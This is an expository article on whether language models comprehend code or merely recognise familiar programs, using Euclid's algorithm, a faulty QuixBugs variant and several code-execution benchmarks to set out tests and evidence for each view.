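# Telling Code Comprehension Apart from Recognition of Familiar Programs in Language Models

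## What it means to understand a program, and why a correct answer does not show it

Code comprehension is the ability to say what a program does on new inputs, using the program's text and the rules of its language. Language models now answer many questions about code correctly, and programmers rely on those answers when they review or repair software. A model may answer correctly because it worked out what the code does. Or it may have used template recognition, which means it noticed that the code resembles a well-known program and answered based on that program, without checking what this code does.

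Comprehension and recognition are hard to tell apart because code that looks like a well-known routine usually is that routine, so recognition usually gives the right answer. Finding out which one produced an answer requires programs on which the two lead to different answers.

### Text, behaviour and the trace between them

A program's behaviour is what happens when a computer runs its source text, the code a programmer writes. For each input, the program produces a result, stops with an error, or runs forever. Two programs with almost no lines in common can behave identically, and swapping two items on one line can make a working program run forever.

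Euclid's algorithm makes a good example because it is so short. It finds the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, the largest number that divides both without remainder. In the programming language Python it reads:

```
def gcd(a, b):
    if b == 0:
        return a
    else:
        return gcd(b, a % b)
```

The expression `a % b` is the remainder when a is divided by b. If b is zero, the function returns a. Otherwise it calls itself with b as the first argument and the remainder as the second. The last line relies on the equation gcd(a, b) = gcd(b, a % b). *An Introduction to Discrete Mathematics* (2026) proves it by showing that any number that divides both a and b also divides the remainder, and any number that divides both b and the remainder also divides a, so both pairs have the same common divisors. The numbers shrink until the second is zero. The University of Vermont's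 *Euclid's Algorithm (GCD)* explains that the first number is then the answer, because the greatest common divisor of a and zero is a.

The names a and b are variables, labels for values that can change as the program runs. The program's state consists of the values of all its variables at one moment, together with the line the computer has reached. An execution trace is a step-by-step record of which lines run and what values the variables take.

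Lin, Koppel and colleagues, in *QuixBugs*, published a set of 40 classic algorithms in 2017, each with a fault on a single line. The programs came from a contest in which programmers had one minute to find the fix and win $100. The faulty greatest-common-divisor function in the set differs from the one above only in its last line, which reads `return gcd(a % b, b)`. Here are both versions on the numbers 35 and 21:

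| Call | Textbook version | QuixBugs version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | gcd(35, 21) | gcd(35, 21) |
| 2 | gcd(21, 14) | gcd(14, 21) |
| 3 | gcd(14, 7) | gcd(14, 21) |
| 4 | gcd(7, 0), returns 7 | gcd(14, 21), and so on for ever |

In the faulty version, 35 % 21 gives 14, so the next call is gcd(14, 21). Because 14 is smaller than 21, 14 % 21 is also 14, and the function makes the same call again. The second argument never changes, so the test for zero succeeds only if the caller passes zero for it. On every other input, the function keeps calling itself until Python reaches its recursion limit and raises an error.

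This fault is easy to miss because its mathematics is sound. *Loop invariants* (2012), a survey of how to argue that programs are correct, lists gcd(a, b) = gcd(a mod b, b) among the basic properties of the greatest common divisor. Every pair in the faulty run has 7 as its greatest common divisor, but the run gets no closer to stopping. A reader who checks the formula but skips the trace will judge the function correct and answer 7, as will a reader who notices only the name `gcd` and a remainder.

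Models have given both kinds of answer. In *An Analysis of the Automatic Bug Fixing Performance of ChatGPT*, Sobania, Hanna and colleagues (2023) gave the faulty function to that winter's version of ChatGPT, which named Euclid's algorithm and said that the implementation appeared correct. None of four attempts produced the fix. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Claude Haiku 5.5, which could reason at length but not run code, traced gcd(35, 21) to gcd(14, 21) and pointed out that this call repeats.

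### What comprehension lets a reader do

Researchers cannot observe comprehension directly, so they define it by what it makes possible. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) starts from the needs of software maintainers, who must be able to predict a program's behaviour reliably, however it is written and whatever input it receives. The paper uses output prediction as a proxy for this ability. The model gets a program and an input and must state the result without running any code.

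Output prediction is one of several abilities that should come together in a reader who understands the function above. Given 30759 and 9126, such a reader can get to 3. Asked for the state at the second call on (35, 21), the reader can say that a holds 21 and b holds 14. Shown the QuixBugs version, the reader can point to the last line and name an input that exposes it. (Not every input will do. On (9, 0) both versions return 9.)

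The reader can also judge whether two programs are equivalent, meaning that they behave alike on every permitted input. A course file from East Carolina University has a version that tests whether the first argument is zero and otherwise calls `gcd(y % x, x)`. It looks much like the faulty QuixBugs line because the remainder comes first. On 35 and 21 it goes through (21, 35), (14, 21), (7, 14) and (0, 7), and returns 7. The QuixBugs version gets stuck at (14, 21), but this one continues because it swaps the two numbers at each step. A reader has to follow the values to see that this version works and the QuixBugs version does not.

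A reader can work out p(x), what a program p does on an input x, by comprehension or by template recognition. Comprehension gives the answer p(x), while template recognition gives t(x), where t is the remembered program that p resembles. A question can tell the two apart only if p(x) and t(x) differ, or if the reader remembers no such t.

Testing a model on new inputs rules out a memorised answer but not a memorised program. If p is a faithful copy of Euclid's algorithm, then p(x) equals t(x) for every input x. A model that has recognised the routine can run its remembered copy on new pairs of numbers, or find the greatest common divisor of 35 and 21 by factoring them into 5 × 7 and 3 × 7, without reading the last line. Program-level strict robustness (PSR), a stricter measure that Spiess and colleagues introduce, has the same limit. It is the share of programs for which a model predicts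 the output correctly on every tested input. PSR detects models that are right on some inputs and wrong on others, but a model with the right template and reliable arithmetic would still score perfectly.

### How models come to know some programs so well

A language model is trained to predict how a text continues. It assigns probabilities to possible continuations, and training adjusts its parameters to make the actual one more likely. This does not favour working out what a program does over recalling it. For example, after `if b == 0: return a`, a model can predict `gcd(b, a % b)` only because that continuation is common in its training data.

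The code in the training text comes largely from public repositories, the shared folders where programmers keep a project's files. The Stack, a widely used open collection, began with 51.76 billion files from GitHub, the largest host of such repositories, according to *7B Fully Open Source Moxin-LLM/VLM* (2024). The recipe in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) also starts from permissively licensed public repositories, in 14 programming languages.

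This material repeats itself heavily. Lopes, Maj and colleagues (2017), in *DéjàVu*, mapped 428 million files on GitHub and found only 85 million distinct ones. Builders of training sets therefore remove near-copies. The procedure in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) is typical. It represents each file by its runs of five consecutive tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). For two files with sets of runs A and B it estimates the Jaccard similarity, the number of runs they share divided by the number that occur in either:

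J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Deduplication groups files with a similarity of about 0.7 or more and keeps one file from each group. For the original Stack, a threshold of 0.85 marked about 40% of the permissively licensed files as duplicates.

But the filter compares whole files. If two files of several hundred lines share only the five lines of Euclid's algorithm, it keeps both. *Automated Program Repair* (2024) warns of this gap for duplicated functions. Comparing smaller pieces has not closed it. *OpenCoder* (2024) also compared chunks of 4,096 tokens, but this removed only another 0.04 billion tokens of Python, and a chunk of that size is still far longer than a greatest-common-divisor function. Some newer training sets add more repetition by including every past version of every file. *Git History Is a Pangenome* (Chopra, 2026) found that all the past versions in a typical repository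 together come to about 19 times the size of the present code, and that similarity-based filtering across versions would reduce this to about twice.

So the same few lines reach a model repeatedly. A Python file from the teaching project FOSSEE, a Java file from a course at Chalmers and the C++ code in Algorithmica's *Binary GCD* all test whether b is zero, return a if it is, and otherwise call the function again with b and `a % b`. Rosetta Code's *Greatest common divisor* collects solutions to the same task in many languages. A canonical program is a routine like this one, which appears many times in public code in nearly the same form. Binary search, the standard way to look something up in a sorted list, is another.

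Language models are more likely to memorise text that occurs often in their training data. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) grouped training passages by how often they occurred, from 2 to 900 times, and found a log-linear trend: each doubling of the count adds roughly the same amount to the share of passages that a model can reproduce word for word. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) found that more frequent code snippets were also more likely to be memorised, with odds ratios of 3.17 in its analysis by snippet type and 8.91 in its analysis by code type. These results give good reason to think that a model has the template for Euclid's algorithm. But both papers measure verbatim reproduction, so they do not show whether the model answers from that template when somebody asks about the code on the page.

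### Four cases

A program can look familiar or unfamiliar, and it can behave as the well-known routine does or differently. That makes four cases. For the unfamiliar pair, take the East Carolina version and strip out the helpful names:

```
def f(p, q):
    if p == 0:
        return q
    return f(q % p, p)
```

This function still computes the greatest common divisor. Changing the last line to `return f(p, q % p)` breaks it. On (35, 21), the remainder 21 % 35 is 21, so the function calls itself with the same arguments.

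| Appearance | Behaviour | Example, on (35, 21) | Answer from template recognition | Answer from comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Usual | Textbook `gcd(b, a % b)` | 7, right | 7, right |
| Familiar | Altered | QuixBugs `gcd(a % b, b)` | 7, wrong | Never returns, right |
| Unfamiliar | Usual | `f(q % p, p)` | A guess | 7, right |
| Unfamiliar | Altered | `f(p, q % p)` | A guess | Never returns, right |

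A reader may guess from a remembered detail instead of at random. One who remembers only that the remainder goes second will misjudge both unfamiliar programs, rejecting the one that works and accepting the one that doesn't.

Almost all items in ordinary benchmarks belong in the top row. Someone building an output-prediction test collects working functions, runs them on some inputs and records the results as the right answers. Nothing in that procedure disguises a function or makes it behave differently from how it looks. *When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical item, a Python class for the game Minesweeper with names such as `MinesweeperGame` and `check_won`. The names are accurate, so a model can rely on them without being misled. Some items in any benchmark will not resemble a well-known program and belong further down the table, but the benchmark does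 not mark which ones, and the total score mixes them with the rest. In the top row both routes lead to the same answer, so even a score of 99% there does not show which one the model used.

The sorting into rows also depends on the model. Familiar means frequent in *that model's* training data. Outsiders can rarely inspect that data, and what is familiar changes over time. The QuixBugs repository is public and keeps corrected Python versions alongside the faulty ones. A model trained on it could recognise the faulty function as the well-known broken one and report the bug without tracing anything. Filters against such contamination work from lists. The October 2026 recipe removes solutions to several named benchmarks, but QuixBugs is not one of them. An altered program therefore works best as a test when the alteration is new.

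### Why each test needs a control

A change to a program or its input can make the question harder even for a reader who fully understands the program. So a model that does well on the top row and badly on a lower one was not necessarily matching templates.

For one thing, the trace may get longer. If 34 replaces 35 in the running example, the textbook function needs seven further calls after the first instead of three, because 34 and 21 are neighbouring Fibonacci numbers, which make Euclid's algorithm take the most steps for inputs of their size. The code is the same and the numbers are no bigger, but there are more than twice as many steps where a mistake could occur. Spiess and colleagues found that models in general predict outputs less accurately as the number of decisions along the trace grows.

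Disguising a program can also make it harder to follow. Le and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3 to simulate 37 fairly complex programs step by step. It was right 90.0% of the time with the original names, 89.8% with names from an unrelated field such as medicine, and 69.3% with names made of look-alike characters, such as long strings of ones. Both disguises remove the helpful names, so both should have lowered accuracy if the model had depended on those names. Most of the 20-point drop therefore probably comes from trouble telling the look-alike names apart. With only 37 programs, the size of the drop is a rough estimate.

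A prompt that asks for an output can also lead a model to supply one when the program, like the faulty greatest-common-divisor function, has none. Spiess and colleagues gave GPT-5.2, at its default settings, runs that end in an error, but kept their usual prompt with its blank for a value. The model named the right error in only about 15% of these runs. They suggest that models may invent a plausible value to comply with the request. A model that answers 7 for the QuixBugs function under such a prompt may likewise be giving a value because the prompt asks for one.

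In code review, a model can instead be biased toward calling programs faulty. A model that calls every program faulty will correctly flag a buggy QuixBugs program without reading it, so Farrag had each model judge correct programs too.

The bottom half of the table can serve as the control for the top half. If never-ending programs are simply hard, a model should stumble over them whether or not they look like Euclid's algorithm. If the template is to blame, the familiar-looking one should do extra damage. With S for the share of correct answers in each case, the extra damage is

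[S(familiar, usual) − S(familiar, altered)] − [S(unfamiliar, usual) − S(unfamiliar, altered)]

If a model scores 95% and 55% on the familiar pair and 80% and 70% on the unfamiliar pair, altering the behaviour lowers its score by 40 points when the code looks familiar and by 10 when it does not. The 10-point drop is due to the harder question, and the extra 30 points are due to the resemblance. For a model that works out what each program does from its code, this difference between the two drops should be close to zero, however hard the programs are, unless its scores are so near 0 or 100% that they cannot move much further.

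## The view that models match code to templates they remember

Some researchers expect that extra damage to be large because they think language models answer questions about code mainly from memory. ARC Prize, which runs a competition with puzzles meant to be new to every model, calls this "memorize, fetch, apply" in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). In its account, a model acquires millions of small programs during training, then retrieves the one that best fits the prompt and runs it on the input.

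*Thinking Machines* (2025) argues that when models seem to keep track of a program's variables, they are reproducing regularities in the code they were trained on, and that the tracking breaks down when a program departs from familiar templates. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) similarly reports that open models kept relying on what they had learned in training even when the prompt supplied the formal rules of the language.

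ARC Prize judged that OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, could combine stored pieces into a new program while working on a task, which earlier models could not do.

### What training rewards

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, argue that a model's behavior follows from its training to predict text. They gave GPT-4 a simple cipher to decode. A cipher's rule fixes the answer, so accuracy should not depend on how likely the decoded message is. But GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when the message was a likely sequence of words and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one.

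*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) traces this pattern to Bayes' rule:

P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) × P(answer)

If a model decoded perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong answer, so the second would make no difference. If its decoding is only approximate, the second factor biases it towards common text, such as 7 after `gcd(35, 21)`.

Recall can also give accurate predictions without tracing the code. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 functions in the training text that are named `gcd` and contain a remainder operation compute the greatest common divisor. A model that relies on the name and the remainder is then right about 99.9% of these functions, and learning to trace the code could improve its predictions only for the other 0.1%. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) accept in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*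 that using names this way is expected and often helpful, but they found that models generally did worse when names were missing or misleading.

Models can recognise familiar programs by cues other than names. *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026) found that models could still identify most implementations of known algorithms after the names had been obfuscated. So a model that handles renamed code correctly may have recognised the routine by its structure.

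### Bender and Koller's argument about Java

If recall is this easy, training puts little pressure on models to learn what code does. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, go further and argue that a model trained only on text cannot learn it. They distinguish form, the marks on a page or the bytes in a file, from meaning, which links form to something outside language.

Bender and Koller define the meaning of Java as the set of all pairs (e, i), where e is a program and i is the function from inputs to outputs that e performs when compiled and run. They imagine a model that is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs, and is then asked to execute a program. They call this test ridiculous, and mean it to be, because the training data does not show what any program does, and more code of the same kind would not either.

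Real repositories contain many inputs and outputs, though the argument assumes that the text has none. Programmers write unit tests, short pieces of code that run a function and check its result, such as `assertEquals(gcd(35, 21), 7)`. Bender and Koller concede that a model could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from these tests, but add that its developers would first have to equip it to identify and interpret them.

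Julian Michael disputes that last step in *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020). A model that has read `assertEquals(gcd(35, 21),` has to predict what comes next, which is usually the value the function returns. Predicting text therefore includes evaluating code, and nobody has to point out the tests. Other clues are less direct. For example, programs almost always look up list items at positions that exist, so a model can learn something about the arithmetic that produced those positions.

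Michael also acknowledges a weakness in his reply, which is that programmers choose which results to test, so a model may learn their habits instead of Java's rules. This gives the template view some support. Most published tests of a `gcd` function accompany a working one, so a model does just as well on them by remembering the routine as by tracing it.

### What Merrill and colleagues proved

Would tests carry enough information if a learner had an unlimited supply? Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, turned this into a mathematical question. They replace unit tests with an oracle that never makes a mistake. The learner names two expressions, e and e′, and a context κ, the program text around them. Writing ⟦e | κ⟧ for the value of e in that context, the oracle replies:

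- 1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧
- 0 otherwise

The learner builds a representation of each expression from a finite number of questions to the oracle. A second procedure, which cannot consult the oracle, then receives two representations and a context, and must decide correctly for every context whether the expressions have the same value there.

Their first theorem shows that this is possible for any language in which an expression has the same value wherever it is valid, a property they call strong transparency. In ordinary arithmetic, for example, 2+6 is always 8. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, checks whether each one equals the expression, and stores the position of the first match. Two expressions have the same value exactly when they have the same stored position. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) tested this with real models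 and found that those trained only on expressions from a transparent logic language learned to evaluate them.

Variables break transparency because the value of x + 6 depends on x. For the second theorem, Merrill and colleagues built a family of languages based on Python, each with its own hidden number m, which may be infinite. Every program contains a visible number n and a function `leq()` that returns whether n is less than m. The learner has to work out when `leq()` has the same value as `True`.

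Suppose the learner asks about n = 1, 10 and 1,000 and is told each time that the two are equal. Those answers fit both an infinite m and m = 1,001, so the learner ends up with the same representations in both cases. Yet at n = 2,000, `leq()` is true in one language and false in the other. Any finite list of questions leaves some pair of languages that the learner can't tell apart, so no learner can succeed for the whole family.

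This result has limited bearing on real code because it tolerates no errors and needs a hidden number with no upper limit. Merrill and colleagues note that if n has a maximum, the learner can find what it needs by binary search in about log n questions. If m is known, the difficulty disappears. The theorem therefore doesn't show that Python is unlearnable, although the first theorem gives no guarantee for Python either, since Python has variables.

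It also matters that the questions stop before the final context arrives, because a coding agent that can run the program at n = 2,000 sees the answer. For a model that cannot run code, the theorem shows that finitely many examples cannot guarantee perfect performance, but a human who learned the language from examples would face the same limit.

### Training on what programs do

Some developers now train models on records of code being executed. *CWM* (2025), from Meta's FAIR CodeGen team, shares one claim with the template view, that training on code as ordinary text is "not sufficient". The team ran more than 120 million Python functions and recorded the local variables after each line. It trained a model on these traces and on 3 million records of agents editing files and running commands, then used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The resulting reasoning model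 scored 94.3% on the output-prediction part of the benchmark CruxEval in September 2025.

Bender and Koller's premise fails for such a model, and they say their argument does not cover training data that go beyond form. A model can learn something about the intermediate steps even from outputs alone. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a small model on programs that steer a robot around a grid, each preceded by five pairs of starting and final grids. The training text did not include the intermediate grids, but the researchers could partly recover them from the model's internal activity.

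None of this shows that a model uses what it learned about execution when it processes a familiar program. A model can memorize traces as templates too, and 120 million traced functions will include many copies of the same routines. Ordinary code also shows little of its own execution. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) found that models with a suitable design can learn to track a program's state if print statements reveal every intermediate value. Real programs rarely print every value, and some of their branches depend on random numbers or responses from outside services, which do not appear in the code.

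The argument from training now supports only a claim about habit. A model trained on tests and traces could follow the code, but relying on a familiar name may still be easier.

### The binomial coefficient

*Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen, 2026) illustrates this template matching with a Java function, `binomialCoefficient`. The binomial coefficient C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The function first replaces k with n − k if that is smaller, which saves work without changing the answer. It then sets the result to 1 and loops over i from 0 to k − 1, each time multiplying the result by `n - i` and dividing it by `i + 1`.

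Asked for the output with n = 3 and k = 2, the model described the loop in general terms and then answered 3 "because the binomial coefficient C(3,2) is 3". The researchers next gave the function and its variables meaningless names and added code that does nothing. This time the model went through the conditions one by one, reduced k to 1, traced one pass of the loop and again answered 3.

Rong and colleagues say they prompted Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, but they credit the answer on the readable version to GPT-4, so the comparison may be between two models as well as two versions of the code. Both answers are correct, so the only evidence of a shortcut is the written explanation, which may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Changing `i + 1` to `i + 2` would make a better test. The function would then return 1, because Java drops the fraction when it divides 3 by 2, while the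 formula would still give 3.

The main experiment used four open models from before 2025, none of which could run code. For each question, the model had to label a statement about a program's result true or false. Obfuscation lowered every model's first-attempt accuracy on both benchmarks by 6 to 12 points.

Rong and colleagues then tried to win back the loss by steering attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it produces the next one. A separate program analysis picks out the code that both depends on the input and affects the output. Each token k gets a relevance score p(k), and steering changes its attention weight A(k) in proportion to

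A(k) × (p(k) + ε)^β

where β sets the strength and ε is a small constant. The model's parameters stay the same. For Qwen2.5-7B on the Java version of HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, accuracy was 76.5% on the original code, 64.0% after obfuscation and 77.4% with steering. Across all models and both benchmarks, steering recovered between 28% of the loss and slightly more than all of it.

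These models could often get the answer from the obfuscated text, but only with help. That supports the claim about habit more than any claim that they can't follow code. However, steering does part of the model's work, since the analysis has already found the lines that matter. Steering didn't help when the obfuscation rewrote arithmetic or inverted a condition, where the difficulty lies inside a single expression.

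The evidence that names in particular caused the errors is mixed. Renaming did the most damage on HumanEval, where it cut Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy to 40.2%. But a model that has only lost a cue should guess, and would score about 50% if true and false statements were equally common. The lower score suggests another problem, such as unusable replies or a bias towards one answer. On the Java version of CruxEval, adding useless code did more damage than renaming.

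Few of the explanations rely on shortcuts. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled, and people then checked, 150 samples from questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered correctly in every run. Of the explanations for readable code, 74.2% went through the execution step by step and only 6.3% relied on names or other surface cues, compared with 10.7% for obfuscated code. The binomial answer is therefore not typical. A better sign of recall is that 16.1% of the replies on readable code gave an answer with no reasoning, compared with 2.7% on obfuscated code.

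Another result fits the template view better. Qwen2.5-14B labelled 94.6% of the statements about the original HumanEval programs correctly, but it scored only 40.1 out of 100, even with partial credit, when asked to list the lines that would run. The two scores are not on the same scale, and a reader can work out a program's result without listing every line. Still, the model was often right about outputs without being able to list the steps that produced them.

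### Three claims about memory

Claims that a model is "just remembering" differ in what they say it remembers, and evidence against one may leave the others standing.

The narrowest version of this view is that the model has memorized the test item and its answer. For a given benchmark, that version is wrong if the model does equally well on comparable items written after its training ended.

A broader claim is that the model has stored what a routine usually does. Testing the model on new inputs cannot refute this, but testing it on newly altered programs can, if altering a familiar program lowers the model's accuracy no more than altering an unfamiliar one. Claude Haiku 5.5's correct diagnosis of the QuixBugs function is some evidence against the claim, though the model may already have known that fault.

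The claim that models store small fragments and combine them is the hardest to test. *Faith and Fate* (2023) broke multi-step problems into graphs of their intermediate steps. The chains of steps behind a model's right answers had appeared in the training data much more often than those behind its wrong answers. The paper takes this as a sign of pattern matching, though it is a correlation. If the claim is true of code, models should make errors wherever known fragments are combined in a new arrangement. The claim would be refuted if a model were just as accurate on arrangements missing from its training data as on equally long ones that were there.

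Testing this view requires knowing the training data, as Jin and Rinard did. Their training programs all had at least six commands, so the model could not have retrieved the states of shorter programs from memory. They use this to argue against retrieval.

Whether remembering fragments differs from comprehension depends on how large the fragments are. If they are single operations, and a model combines them correctly in any order, then remembering them amounts to knowing and applying the rules of the language, which is comprehension. Anyone who holds this view therefore has to specify a minimum fragment size larger than a single operation. Researchers can test even single operations by giving familiar operators new meanings, as Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, or by using esoteric languages whose notation a model has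 rarely seen.

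## The view that models work out what a program does

The opposing view is that language models work through code step by step, applying individual operations in whatever order the program requires, and sometimes make mistakes, as people do in long division. If so, a model should be able to predict the output of a program that resembles no well-known routine. Its mistakes should also look like calculation errors rather than correct answers about a more familiar program.

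### Short programs with no famous original

The usual test of the first prediction is CRUXEval, a set of 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024), in *CRUXEval*, had a language model write them. They gave Code Llama 34B the name of one of 69 built-in Python operations on text, lists and dictionaries, and asked for a new function that used it, with five inputs to try. They ran the resulting 102,000 functions to get the right outputs. Then they discarded any that needed awkward arithmetic, gave random results or ran for too long, so that a good programmer could do each remaining one in about a minute without notes, and drew 800 at random. One of them, condensed to a single line, comes to this:

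```
def f(text):
    return text.rstrip("a").rstrip("e")
```

The operation `rstrip("a")` removes any run of the letter a from the right end of a string. In the output prediction task, GPT-4 had to say what `f("xxxxaaee")` returns. The string ends in e, so the first step removes nothing. The second step removes both e's, which leaves "xxxxaa". GPT-4 answered "xxxx", which would be right if the two steps were reversed, so the error could be a slip. A reader who understood that the function strips a's and e's, but didn't follow the order, would also give this answer.

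In input prediction, the model gets an output and has to supply any input that produces it. Given the output "xxxxaa", GPT-4 offered "xxxxaae", which is correct.

In early 2024, GPT-4 answered 63% of the output questions and 67% of the input questions correctly when it answered directly. Its scores rose to 81% and 75% when it wrote out its reasoning first. Code Llama 34B, also writing out its reasoning, scored 46% and 50%. By 2026, output prediction on CRUXEval no longer challenged the best models. Spiess and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored about 99% at default settings, without running code.

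Recall of canonical programs can't easily explain such scores. The function above is not a famous routine, and nobody could remember what functions like it usually return. A model might remember what `rstrip` does, but that is knowledge of the programming language. Contamination is a more serious worry. The items have been public since early 2024, and GPT-5.2 lost about 20 points when Spiess and colleagues changed the inputs, though Gemini 3 Pro did not.

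GPT-5.2's score also depended on the wording of the request. When the researchers told it to analyse the type of every variable and report any error the code would raise, its accuracy on the unaltered items fell from 99% to 76%, partly because it began predicting errors in programs that run normally. Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99% under the same instructions. A model that can follow the code shouldn't lose that much accuracy when told to be careful, so Gemini's score is better evidence than GPT-5.2's that models work out what a program does.

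### Steps, real projects and pairs of programs

A right output can hide a wrong trace. To check the steps as well, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM*, built a test called REval from two existing collections of Python exercises. They ran each program with a recorder attached, picked out a statement, and asked four questions about it:

1. Does this statement run on the given input?
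2. What are the value and type of a certain variable after it?
3. Which statement runs next?
4. What does the program output?

GPT-4-Turbo was the best of 15 models. In early 2024, answering directly, it scored 88.4%, 71.4%, 57.7% and 82.6% on the four questions. The average across all models was 61.8% on outputs and only 19.4% on the next statement.

Chen and colleagues also scored consistency, because each question depends on the ones before it. A model earns 1 point for a statement if all four answers are right, 1/2 if only the output is wrong, 1/4 if only the first two answers are right and 1/8 if only the first is. Any other pattern, such as a right output after a wrong next statement, earns nothing. GPT-4-Turbo scored 42.5 out of 100. It would have scored about 35 if its four answers had been right or wrong independently, at the rates above. Its answers were therefore only slightly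 more consistent than independent answers would have been, which weakens the case that it reached outputs by following the steps.

The scoring is somewhat harsh, though. In code without branches, the next statement is the next line, so a reader can identify it without knowing any variable's value.

Exercises are also tidier than working software. For *CodeSense*, Roy, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the code of 744 real projects in Python, C and Java, recorded the values at each statement, and turned the records into about 4,500 questions. The best model they tested was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model from 2024. It got fewer than 30% of single C statements right and about 20% of three-statement Python blocks.

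Those numbers seem to count heavily against the view that models compute what code does, but the failures were concentrated in arithmetic and in calls to library functions. A library function's code is usually somewhere else, so a reader who doesn't already know what the function does has nothing to trace. Missing definitions can be only part of the explanation, though, since adding them to the prompt did not help much. The models still had some information about the values they got wrong, because every model did better when Roy and colleagues asked for a rough range instead of an exact value and showed three worked examples.

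Judging whether two programs are equivalent is harder still, because they must behave the same on every possible input. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 2,400 pairs of programs, half of them equivalent. Some pairs come from compilers and similar tools, which rewrite code while preserving its behaviour. Others are contest entries, such as two programs for the Fibonacci numbers, one using recursion and the other a loop. The best of the 17 models tested was o3-mini, an early reasoning model, which scored 78.0%, compared with 50% for guessing.

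Pairs that differed only in their variable names were the easiest, with a best score of 91.2%. o3-mini reached 59.0% on programs for graphics processors, which a tool had restructured heavily. Models tended to classify two programs as behaving differently when their structure differed a lot. The template view predicts this mistake of judging behaviour by appearance.

### Exact outputs and intermediate values in longer programs

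The tests so far use either short programs or older models. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (October 2026) uses longer programs and newer models. Its benchmark contains 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs. Of these cases, 340 use solutions to hard contest problems, 30 use textbook algorithms, and 30 use a single routine from the NetworkX library with different inputs. The models had no tools and could not run code.

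Each case has four questions. One of the contest programs shows how they fit together. It goes through a string of zeros and ones, one character at a time, with `cnt0`, `cnt1` and `ans` all starting at zero. Each pass of its main loop first works out two new values:

| Character | `dp0` becomes | `dp1` becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | `cnt0 + cnt1` |
| 1 | `cnt1` | `cnt0 + 1` |

The pass then adds `dp1` to `ans` and copies `dp0` and `dp1` into `cnt0` and `cnt1`. After the last character, the program prints `ans`.

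The first question uses the short input 00110, on which the loop makes 5 passes and the program prints 9. The second uses the same code with 01 repeated 501 times as input, so the loop makes 1,002 passes and the program prints 251502. The other two questions each ask for the values of several variables at a checkpoint in the long run. Before pass 502, `ans` is 63250 and both `cnt1` and `dp1` are 500. After the loop, `ans` is 251502 and both `cnt1` and `dp1` are 2.

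The table gives the percentage of completed responses that were right, for each model and reasoning setting.

| Model and reasoning setting | Output, short run | Output, long run | State inside loop | State after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
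| GLM-5.3, high | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The three models tested both with full reasoning and with reasoning turned down or off scored between 33 and 55 points lower overall in the second condition. This suggests that the answers didn't come straight from memory, since recalling them should require little written reasoning. But the models may still have used a stored algorithm. A model that recognised the contest problem behind this loop would need room to apply its remembered solution to 1,002 characters.

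The checkpoint questions separate the two explanations better. Remembering how to solve the problem gives the final number, but not the value of `dp1` halfway through, which depends on how this particular programmer wrote the loop. GPT-5.6 Sol still got about two thirds of these states exactly right. It is hard to see how it could do that without following the code, unless it had memorised the program itself.

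The weaker models' results offer more support for the template view. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with high reasoning, predicted 71.0% of the long-run outputs but only 39.8% of the states after the loop. In the example, that state consists of the same final number and two other variables. A model would show this pattern if it often reached the output without working through the variables. The gap could also arise because the checkpoint questions use a modified program and require several values in a fixed format. The paper warns that accuracy alone can't show whether a model simulated the code, found a formula or recognised the algorithm.

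A model that relies on templates should do best on the textbook algorithms, because they are canonical programs. The paper does not develop this comparison. With high reasoning, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 83.3% on the textbook algorithms and 65.9% on the Python contest programs, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored nearly the same on both, at 82.5% and 80.7%. GLM-5.3 did slightly worse on the textbook programs, and Qwen3.8-27B did much worse, at 30.0% against 43.4%. The models therefore showed no consistent advantage on the famous programs, though the two sets differ in more than familiarity and 30 programs is a small sample.

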